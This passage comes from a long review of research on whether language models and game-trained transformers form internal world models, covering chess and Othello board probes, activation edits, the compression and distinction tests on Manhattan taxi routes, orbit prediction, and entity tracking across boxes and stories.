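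Karvonen then tested whether the network uses this board. He found a piece that the network was about to move, for instance a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations at several layers. He did not touch the text, so the input still implied a pawn on c2. He then drew five moves from the network and checked them against a board without the pawn. Over 5,000 positions, the larger network gave these results:

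| | Moves legal on the true board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unedited network does badly on the altered board mainly because it keeps moving the removed pawn. An edit that merely discouraged it from moving that pawn would also raise the share of legal moves well above 40.5 per cent, since most moves by other pieces stay legal. But 92.0 per cent of the edited network's moves are legal without the pawn and only 85.4 per cent are legal with it, so at least 6.6 per cent are legal only if the pawn is gone. Karvonen's example is a queen on d3 moving to c2. At most 0.1 per cent of the unedited network's moves can be of this kind. The edited network therefore treats the square as empty and moves other pieces onto it or through it.

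The edit removed the pawn on c2 from the board that the probes read, but it also made the other pawns less distinct, and 8 per cent of the moves were illegal even on the altered board. These flaws came partly from using the same edit strength for every position. When Karvonen searched for the best strength for each position, about 98 per cent of the moves were legal, though that figure is an upper bound because he picked the strength after seeing the result.

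The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In the smaller network, 85.5 per cent of moves were legal on the altered board after an edit at the fifth of eight layers alone. The figure was 42.5 per cent for an edit at the last layer, barely above the 41.0 per cent without any edit, and 7.7 per cent for one at the first. Hazineh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello.

### Estimating how strong the players are

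In randomly generated Othello games, only the current position helps predict the next move. In human games, the players' skill also matters, because a beginner and an expert tend to choose different moves from the same position. A network that predicts human moves can therefore reduce its errors by estimating the players' strength from the moves so far.

Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent of the available points. Karvonen trained a probe to tell from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35 whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The network's input did not include the ratings. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger network and 69.3 per cent on an untrained copy. It worked best at the last layer, whereas the board was easiest to decode at layer 12 of 16. Karvonen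 suggests that the network computes the board and a range of likely moves, and its estimate of the player's strength then helps determine which move it picks.

To test this, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations while it played. The opponent was Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting (roughly 1300 Elo). From the normal starting position, the larger network's win rate rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. Subtracting the difference instead cut it to 11.9 per cent.

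The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where the edit raised the network's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. This recovered about half of the win rate lost through the random opening. The unedited network probably did badly because random moves resemble those of very weak players, so it predicted more weak moves. Karvonen's probe supports this explanation, since it classed 99.4 per cent of such games as low in skill.

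Player skill is a hidden cause of the moves in a game. It affects how likely a player is to choose each move, but not which moves are legal or how they change the board. In active inference terms, the network infers a hidden state of the process that produced its observations, which includes the players as well as the pieces. The Othello evidence from random games does not show this kind of inference. However, the network is still inferring what players of a certain skill would do, and imitating strong players better can raise its win rate without any comparison of outcomes.

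The experiment also shows a limit of tests that rely on outputs. A network trained to predict moves may play badly because it is predicting a weak player's moves, even though it could play better. A poor move is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the position incorrectly. An illegal move is stronger evidence, since even weak players in the training games made legal moves.

### What human games add and what they can hide

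Li and colleagues had much less success reading the board from the Othello network trained on championship games than from the one trained on random games. This left open whether networks form a good record of the board only when they train on huge artificial datasets that cover the possible positions evenly. Karvonen suspected that the championship set was too small, and he used about 120 times as many games. His results show that networks can form a good record of the board from human games. They don't isolate the effect of quantity, because he also switched from Othello to chess, but the study by Toshniwal and colleagues also suggests that quantity matters, since its results improved sharply with more data.

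Human games cover only a small, regular part of the positions that legal play can reach. Kings usually castle, pawns tend to stay near their starting squares, and popular openings recur millions of times. A network could use these regularities to predict what is on squares it has failed to track.

In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained small networks of four designs on 10 million human games to output the full position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. Because the networks received the correct positions during training, the results are not evidence of what next-token training produces, but they show that high accuracy on human games can hide errors that appear in random games. At the largest size, about 40 million weights, all four designs got at least 99.95 per cent of positions exactly right in new human games. In games of random legal moves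 cut to the same lengths, they got between 96.60 and 99.03 per cent. In full-length random games, which are usually longer than human games, the best network got about 80 per cent, and one design that had scored 98.71 per cent on the shortened random games fell to 61.19 per cent.

Karvonen tested his board probes on human games, so their 99.6 per cent accuracy may partly reflect where pieces usually stand. The deletion experiment is less open to this objection, because the network responded to a change to one square that did not follow from the moves played.

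*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models trained on several kinds of data against an adversary that writes legal games meant to make a model answer with an illegal move. The adversary searches for worst cases, which an average such as 99.8 per cent legal moves does not measure. The paper also reports that linear board probes have "a limited causal connection" with the models' predictions. This finding is in tension with Karvonen's result. His layer-by-layer figures show that the same edit can work well at one layer and do nothing at another, so the success of his best edits doesn't guarantee that every board readable from a chess model influences its predictions.

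### Features that nobody labelled in advance

A probe can find only what a researcher trains it to find. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which need no labels for the board. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the chess model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. It approximates an activation vector x as Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ + b, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant vector. A penalty in training keeps most of the fᵢ at or near zero.

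The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess network from Karvonen's earlier study and more than 500 on Othello-GPT, using activations from after the sixth layer. Many features reflected only surface details, such as the presence of a certain character, but others matched facts about the game. One feature in the chess network was active when the player to move had a knight on f3. Another was active when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. A third was active for moves that answer a diagonal check by blocking it with a piece that is then pinned.

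Karvonen and colleagues listed 768 possible facts about a chessboard, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and looked for the feature that best matched each fact. With so many features to choose from, some could match by luck. To guard against this, they added a second measure, in which they took features that indicated a fact with at least 95 per cent precision in 1,000 games and used them to rebuild the board in 1,000 other games.

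This makes it less likely that the probes created the boards found in the earlier experiments, since a procedure that was never given the facts about the board found some of the same ones. The researchers still chose which facts to look for, as they acknowledge, and a match between a feature and a fact is only a correlation.

### Chess positions in general-purpose models

The networks described so far were trained only on chess or Othello. Researchers mostly test general-purpose models by checking their answers. In one common task, the model receives a list of moves and must give the final position in FEN, a standard one-line notation for the contents of the board. In *ChessGPT* (2023), the two general-purpose baseline models produced FEN strings that were less than 10 per cent similar to the correct ones.

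Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave this task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not produce a separate reasoning trace. They used 10,000 human games, cut off at lengths from 5 to 50 moves. Counting correct squares can overstate a model's accuracy, because a board missing one king is still more than 98 per cent correct. They instead drew random four-move continuations that were legal on the model's board and measured the fraction that were also legal on the true board. The average fell from about 0.6 in the shortest games to 0.015 in the longest. The chance that a single next move was legal stayed close to one, so a model can keep producing legal moves long after its account of the whole position has become inaccurate. Harang and colleagues caution that changing the wording of the prompt, or asking the model to write out intermediate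 steps, could change the results substantially.

Models that write a long reasoning trace do far better. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 models without tools, six of them both with and without such a trace. One category covers basic tasks, such as listing every legal move in a position or writing the FEN code for the position reached after 1 to 15 further moves. An answer must be completely right to count, so one missing legal move makes it wrong. GPT-5 with a reasoning trace scored 97 per cent in this category, which has 1,100 questions, 300 of them on the position after given moves. Even if all its errors were among those 300, it answered nearly nine in ten of them correctly.

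The questions about given moves require action-conditioned prediction, though only for described actions.

Across all categories, including tactics and position evaluation, the trace raised GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 79.3 per cent, DeepSeek V3.1's from 39.6 to 56.4 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 41.7 to 51.8. A model can write out the position in its trace after each move and read it back, so these scores do not show how much of the board it could keep in its activations alone. Even with the trace, GPT-5 sometimes misplaced a knight or invented a piece. Overall performance improved significantly when Wen and colleagues listed the pieces in the prompt.

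The other recent tests vary in how much tracking they require. *LLM CHESS* (2025) lets a model request the current board and the legal moves before each turn, so it can play whole games without tracking anything. In the blindfold games in the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the model receives only the opponent's latest move and must track every capture, castling and promotion itself. The developer presents four representative games, played to checkmate against three unnamed models and Stockfish at about 2100 Elo. These games show that such play is possible, but they don't provide an error rate.

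*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, at its High setting, can work out how a given position might have arisen. The model did not produce the required final answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 with code. The benchmark has only 12 tasks, and they are much harder than following a game forwards, where each move from a known position has exactly one result. A position may have a huge number of possible histories, and the solver must separate what could have happened from what must have happened. The failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the model can keep track of a game in progress.

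*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examined what models write when they comment on chess positions. Open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided mistakes about the current board, but without tools they made errors in variations, the lines of play that a commentator suggests but nobody has played. These lines looked plausible at first but became inconsistent with the position after several moves. When the models could query the board and check whether moves were legal, most of the basic errors disappeared. The remaining errors were mainly misjudgments about whether an idea would work, for example because the model had overlooked a defence.

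## Whether different routes to the same state are treated alike

Most of the Othello and chess tests examine one position at a time. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare a model's predictions after different histories that lead to the same state. Suppose that in one story Mara empties a cup, and in another she empties it, turns it upside down and turns it upright again. Both stories leave the cup upright and empty, so the same things can happen next. If a model predicts that the tap can fill the cup after the first story but not after the second, it has made a mistake that a researcher can detect without looking at the activations.

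Conversely, if two stories leave the cup in different states, some continuation must fit one story and not the other, or the difference would not matter to anything that follows. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, makes this precise for worlds with finitely many states and fixed transitions. Two histories are equivalent if they allow exactly the same continuations, and the smallest machine that describes such a world has one state for each group of equivalent histories.

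### Legal moves without a board

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered such a world if, after every possible history, it accepts all the legal next steps and no others. But a model that is nearly always right about the next step can still be very far from full recovery. Their example is a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column still has room.

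A model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts an illegal move only when a column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states without a full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent. In those states, all the model's predictions are legal, even though it has no information about the board.

Single moves are a weak test here because two very different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. Their legal moves differ only once a column is full on one board and not on the other. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence that separates them has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. A good test therefore needs long continuations that separate the two states.

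### The compression and distinction scores

A perfect model would accept, after any history, exactly the continuations that are legal from the state that history leads to. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each token in it a probability above a threshold, which they set at 0.01.

The compression test uses two histories, s₁ and s₂, that lead to the same state. The pair passes if the model accepts every continuation after s₂ that it accepts after s₁. The researchers can't check every continuation, so they sample 30 from the model after s₁ and fail the pair if the model rejects any of them after s₂. The score, called compression precision, is the share of pairs that pass.

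The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. Let D be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and let Dₘ be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. The test gives two scores:

- Distinction recall is the share of D that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
- Distinction precision is the share of Dₘ that really is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

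Both tests are necessary. The model that ignores the Connect 4 board passes every compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west, so the state is the current intersection together with the destination. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides. A second learned from 31 million shortest paths computed after the researchers randomly lengthened some streets to imitate traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks.

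| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models do very well on the older measures. The first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new origin-destination pairs. But the first and second models usually gave different continuations after two routes to the same place. The model trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests. It passed them all when the researchers limited the continuations to a single turn. To judge a longer continuation, a model must work out where each turn leads, so longer continuations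 test how well it predicts transitions as well as how well it tracks the current state.

To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues rebuilt a map for each model from 6,400 routes it generated. Their program draws the real streets along a route as long as the turns match them. Where a route turns but there is no street, the program adds a false one, leading to whichever nearby intersection lets the rest of the route continue longest. The map for the random-walk model contains streets that run in impossible directions and cross over other streets. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

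The control rules out occasional random slips as the explanation, but it does not show that the model's map is wrong. After a random slip, the rest of the route is still correct, so the program can account for the slip by adding one short false street. If a model has a correct map but is wrong about its position, its later turns may fit a different place, and the program has to draw a street to that place instead.

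The models also differed in how well they handled detours. The researchers replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones that still left a possible route to the destination. Replacing 1 per cent of turns cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent cut it to 8 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74 per cent of the time with three quarters replaced. The 74 per cent fell to 51 per cent when the researchers used the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, instead of a random one.

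### Tournament games and seating puzzles

The two Othello networks of Li and colleagues scored very differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. The championship network produced only valid games when it chose every move itself, but when random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of its own, only 5 per cent of its games remained valid. For the other network, more than 95 per cent of games remained valid at every replacement rate tested.

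Part of the championship network's compression failure may be justified. As Karvonen found in chess, the moves so far contain evidence of the players' strength, so two histories that lead to the same board can make different moves likely. A model that predicts players' moves should then assign different probabilities to continuations after each history, and some continuations may fall below the threshold after only one of them. Player strength can't explain the illegal moves after detours, since it doesn't affect which moves are legal.

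Vafa and colleagues tested general-purpose models with puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements still possible given the statements so far. For example, "B is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because both leave only the orders A, B, C and C, B, A. After either statement, a model should therefore accept "A is in seat 1" as possible and reject "A is next to C".

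GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements left only one possible arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on the compression test and 0.56 on distinction recall. Compression scores for the eight models ranged from 0.08 for Llama-2 70B to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B. The 0.53 comes from the paper's table, though its text gives a maximum below 0.40. Success on puzzles with one possible arrangement is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles puzzles with several.

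The scores are low partly because the test is strict. The researchers tried five further statements for each pair of histories, and a pair failed if the model judged even one statement differently for the two histories. If disagreements occurred independently, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would mean that its judgments matched on about 73 per cent of statements (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). That is still a poor result for a world with six possible arrangements. All eight models predate those trained to write long reasoning traces, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

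The taxi test is even stricter, with 30 continuations for each pair. Under the same assumption, a score of 0.50 would mean that about 98 per cent of continuations passed.

### The threshold and the training data

The threshold ε also affects the scores. If a legal turn has a probability of 0.012 after one route and 0.008 after the other, the two predictions are almost the same, but the pair fails at a threshold of 0.01. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with other thresholds on smaller samples. For the model trained on random walks, they found:

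| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, since no threshold makes all three scores perfect. That is correct, but at 0.0001 the model looks much better than its headline score of 0.50 suggests. The result for the shortest-path model is more robust. Its compression score rises to 0.70 at the lowest threshold, but both of its distinction scores stay below 0.40 at every threshold.

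A model can fail the compression test without making an illegal move. It may accept a legal continuation after one history but give it too low a probability after another that leads to the same state. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites theoretical results that training on samples can at best produce a sound model, meaning one that generates only valid sequences but not necessarily all of them. Vafa and colleagues set a higher standard, because a model must also accept every valid continuation.

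The distinction test penalizes models trained on shortest paths for learning the patterns in their data. A perfect model of shortest paths would give almost no probability to legal but roundabout turns, and the test would count those turns as rejected. The compression test also uses random routes that such a model would rarely have seen in training. The collapse after detours is better evidence of a real weakness, because the models then produce invalid routes and don't just show unusual preferences.

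Random walks help because they reach the same intersection by many different routes and continue from it in every legal direction. The amount of data alone does not explain the advantage. The set of noisy shortest paths was more than ten times as large as the set of shortest paths, and the model trained on it was also larger, but that model's compression score was no better. In Othello, the effects of variety and amount of data are harder to separate because the championship set was both less varied and far smaller.

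Longer training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that performance was still changing after one pass through the random walks, which is all the original model received. After six passes, a model trained on ordinary next-token prediction had a compression score of 0.65, and 85 per cent of its routes were valid when random detours replaced three quarters of the turns.

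Teoh and colleagues also tried a training objective that resembles learning a transition function. A small extra network takes the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token, and predicts the final activations at the next position. Training also adjusts the transformer to make this prediction easier, which favours compact summaries of the past. The objective raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes after detours to 95 per cent. Training a model to predict several future tokens, known as multi-token prediction, gave the same share of valid routes after detours but did not improve the compression score, which was 0.64. By contrast, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction raises compression on the taxi routes.

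A third method in the comparison by Teoh and colleagues scored only 0.32 on compression, but 87 per cent of its routes remained valid after detours, slightly more than with ordinary training. A low compression score therefore does not reliably predict fragility across training methods, although the two occurred together in the original study.

### An accurate map and an unreliable position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the taxi model trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. With these directions they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten.

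To test whether the model uses this record, they chose pairs of intersections that are each one turn away from the same destination but need different turns to reach it. When the taxi was at one intersection, they edited the activations to represent the other. The model then chose the correct turn for the other intersection in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8 per cent of cases when the edit used the directions of random intersections instead.

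They also tested the streets by inserting the direction for an intersection, giving the model a turn, and measuring which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. This is direct evidence of a transition function inside the network, since the researchers supplied a state and an action and read off the next state.

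In that experiment, the input already included the turn. A further test by Beckmann and colleagues comes closer to predicting turns the taxi has not taken. For each compass direction, they trained a linear probe to find the next intersection from the model's activations during a ride. The probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal turns at intersections they had not seen in training. However, the activations also encode geographic position, so a probe for "north" could itself have learned to shift the position northwards. The result shows that the next intersection is easy to extract from the activations, but not that the model works out where several possible turns would lead before it picks one.

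Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to the way the network stores the map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a small part of its activation space, and many of these directions overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. This is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the right one too. The signal is particularly weak when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. These situations make up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution, but 5.4 per cent of the states in the routes used to rebuild the map.

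The explanation also covers the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, and the activations correctly indicated that intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, while keeping the routes the same, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

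As a final check, they added the direction for the correct intersection to the activations after every turn. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and success on adversarial detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. These gains support their explanation, but the intervention closed only about a third of the gap to a perfect compression score. The added direction also gave the model its true position, so it cannot reach these scores on its own.

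Researchers can find and alter this model's internal map, so it has a world model in the strict sense. It does not have one in the looser sense, because its outputs do not always match those of a correct map. The model has mostly learned the transition function, but its state tracking becomes unreliable on unfamiliar routes. The two models trained on shortest paths do worse by both standards. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to them, they could identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten, so the original conclusion that these models have poor maps still holds.

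The analysis also shows that the random-walk model has a "goal compass", a signal for the direction of the destination that makes turns towards it more likely. Removing the signal left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach. Like the fixed rule for running the tap, such a signal can guide good choices without any comparison of predicted outcomes.

### Orbits without forces

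A model that treats equal states alike in the task it was trained on might still fail to use those states when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. The correct answers in each set depend only on the state. The researchers then compare the model's answers to pairs of new inputs. The answers should agree when the two inputs have the same state and usually differ when they don't.

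A transformer pretrained on Othello did no better than an untrained copy at treating equal boards alike (0.70 compared with 0.71, where 1 is perfect) and did worse at separating different boards (0.62 compared with 0.84). Models tended to group boards that allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, the board was often wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves. This need not contradict the probe results for Othello-GPT, since a network can hold a record of the board without using it when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

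In their main experiment, a transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new orbits. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on a small share of the true forces, the transformer predicted the remaining ones badly. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, one of which, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), did not include distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the program found the correct law every time.

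The strange formulas suggest that the predictions followed no simple law. The fitting program returns a formula even when the predictions are bad, so the formulas do not show that the network computed five false laws of gravity.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own token with a random starting vector, so the network had to learn which intervals are neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

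In networks that saw the 100 latest positions, linear probes found the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). In networks that saw only the two latest positions, probes found the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The set-up makes this difference likely, because for a short time step Δt the next position is roughly 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt², where r(t) is the current position and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the force, while one that sees half an orbit can fit a curve and continue it. The curve-fitting networks also predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than the original study and did not edit the activations to check that the networks use these quantities.

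Fitting an ellipse is a valid way to represent the state. For one planet orbiting a fixed sun of known mass, the ellipse and the planet's place and direction of travel on it determine all its future motion, just as position and velocity do. If something pushes the planet off course, Newton's laws give the new motion, but continuing the old ellipse gives the wrong answer. No training orbit in either study included a push, so the networks could predict their data very well without learning what an action would change.

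## Following objects through changes described in text

Unlike models trained only on game moves or taxi turns, which cover a single small world, general-purpose language models learn from text about all kinds of situations. Such text rarely states everything that an event changes. If a chest contains only a key and somebody takes the key, the chest is now empty, even if no sentence mentions it. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for such unstated consequences in the activations of two general-purpose models, BART and T5.

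### Reading and editing the contents of beakers

BART and T5 each have an encoder, which turns the input text into activation vectors, and a decoder, which generates the output from those vectors. The researchers first trained both models further on two kinds of text. In Alchemy, the text lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld consists of transcripts of a text game set in rooms containing objects. The researchers then trained linear probes to recover facts from the encoder's activations, such as the amount and colour of the liquid in the second beaker.

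| Share of items with every fact right | Alchemy beakers | TextWorld objects |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Guessing that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Guessing the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

The Alchemy probes read a beaker's final contents from the encoder's activations at the words describing its initial contents, which come before all the instructions. This is possible because each word in these encoders can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. In most current language models, words attend only to earlier words, so the activations at an early word cannot reflect changes described later in the text.

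To edit the state, the researchers wrote two texts that began with the same beakers. One ended by emptying beaker 1 and the other by emptying beaker 2. They encoded both texts and copied the vectors for the description of beaker 2 from the second text into the first. A model that uses these vectors should then treat both beakers as empty, although neither text emptied both. The share of T5's next instructions that were consistent with two empty beakers rose from 37.9 to 75.4 per cent, and BART's rose from 20.4 to 57.7 per cent. The vectors therefore influence what the models write, at least for emptied beakers.

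Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, re-examined the Alchemy probes by separating easy cases from hard ones. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so the beaker still had its initial contents in 62.7 per cent of cases. In another 24.9 per cent it had been emptied, which can be inferred from an instruction to drain it, without knowing what it held before. The probe was right in 86.8 per cent of these easy cases but in only 3.1 per cent of the rest. The editing experiment also used emptied beakers.

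The 3.1 per cent figure may understate the models' ability to track changes, because the hard cases also require arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix. Kim and Schuster did not settle whether the models or the test caused the failures, but they designed a new test that required neither.

### Seven boxes

In the box task, a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations. An operation puts a new object into a box, removes an object, or moves one from box to box. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". Here is a short version with three boxes:

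| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | key | spoon | lamp, pen |
| Put the coin into Box 1 | key | spoon, coin | lamp, pen |
| Remove the pen from Box 2 | key | spoon, coin | lamp |
| Move the key from Box 0 to Box 1 | nothing | spoon, coin, key | lamp |

An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right objects, in any order. Kim and Schuster left out any operation that empties a whole box, because it would make the box's earlier history irrelevant. They also kept separate scores for boxes whose contents had changed and those whose contents hadn't. A model that copies the initial description gets all the unchanged boxes right and all the changed ones wrong.

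Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, tended to repeat the initial description, as did GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained mainly on text. Only text-davinci-003, from the later GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat a baseline that picks objects at random from the clauses that mention the box. After seven operations on the same box, it still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. It did only slightly worse when the two worked examples in its prompt used different objects and phrasing from the test, so it was not merely filling in a template.

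Kim and Schuster also trained T5 on the task. It became almost perfect on new scenarios, while a copy trained from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty. Even when its training examples had at most two operations, the pretrained T5 was right more than 45 per cent of the time on longer sequences. Pretraining on text evidently made tracking easier to learn.

### The effect of training on code

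All three GPT-3.5 models in the study, which had been trained on large amounts of code, outperformed the three GPT-3 models. One of the GPT-3.5 models had received no training on human feedback, so feedback does not explain the advantage. Kim and Schuster suggest that training on programs encourages state tracking more than training on ordinary prose does. For instance, after the lines x = 3 and x = x + 1, the correct output of a later line may depend on x being 4.

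OpenAI had published little about how these models differed. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared open models with versions of the same models trained further on code. The code versions of DeepSeek 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B did clearly better on boxes affected by at least one operation. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. The best model, a 70-billion-weight Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, gave the exact contents of 64.9 per cent of such boxes.

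Further training on mathematics helped little or not at all. For example, it raised Code Llama 34B's score on boxes affected by operations from 45.5 to 47.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues caution that some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The comparison between base and code models has a similar weakness, because Code Llama was trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2 and no model in the study was trained on that much additional prose. The code itself is the most likely cause of the improvement, but more training of any kind may have contributed.

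### Objects in short stories

The box task resembles a puzzle more than ordinary reading. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) instead uses short stories in which somebody tidies a room. In a typical story, Mia puts a pen in a box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts it in the box. The model passes if it gives a higher probability to a continuation in which Mia later picks up the coin from the right place than to one in which she picks it up from a wrong place. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

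The accuracy of Pythia, a family of open models trained mostly on prose, rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million weights to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion. People who chose between two answers were right 79.3 per cent of the time, and Drożdż and Heilbron report that Pythia reached human level at 410 million weights. Replacing the objects with invented words or with absurd objects such as a volcano changed the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both released in 2024, were nearly perfect even on the most complex stories. Human accuracy fell from 89.0 per cent on the simplest stories to 76.0 per cent on the most complex stories that people saw.

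The stories are much easier than the box task, however. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is always the place given in the last sentence about the object. To answer a question about a box, the model must identify every object that ended up there. Some wrong continuations are also easy to reject. In one story, a pen goes into a box and stays there, and the wrong continuation puts it in a basket the story never mentions. Small models' good scores on these stories therefore don't contradict their failures on the box task.

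The results also depend on how the question is asked. OLMo 2 with one billion weights preferred the right continuation in 88.5 per cent of cases, but a version trained to follow instructions named the right place only 55.3 per cent of the time. The comparison with people is limited because they had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a transformer can attend to every word of the story as it answers. The study also does not settle whether training on code is necessary, because the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 include some.

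### What a model gathers when the question comes

These scores don't show how a model arrives at its answer. It might update its record of the boxes after every sentence, or it might wait for the question and then search the text. To find out which, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of CodeLlama-13B in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, with further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

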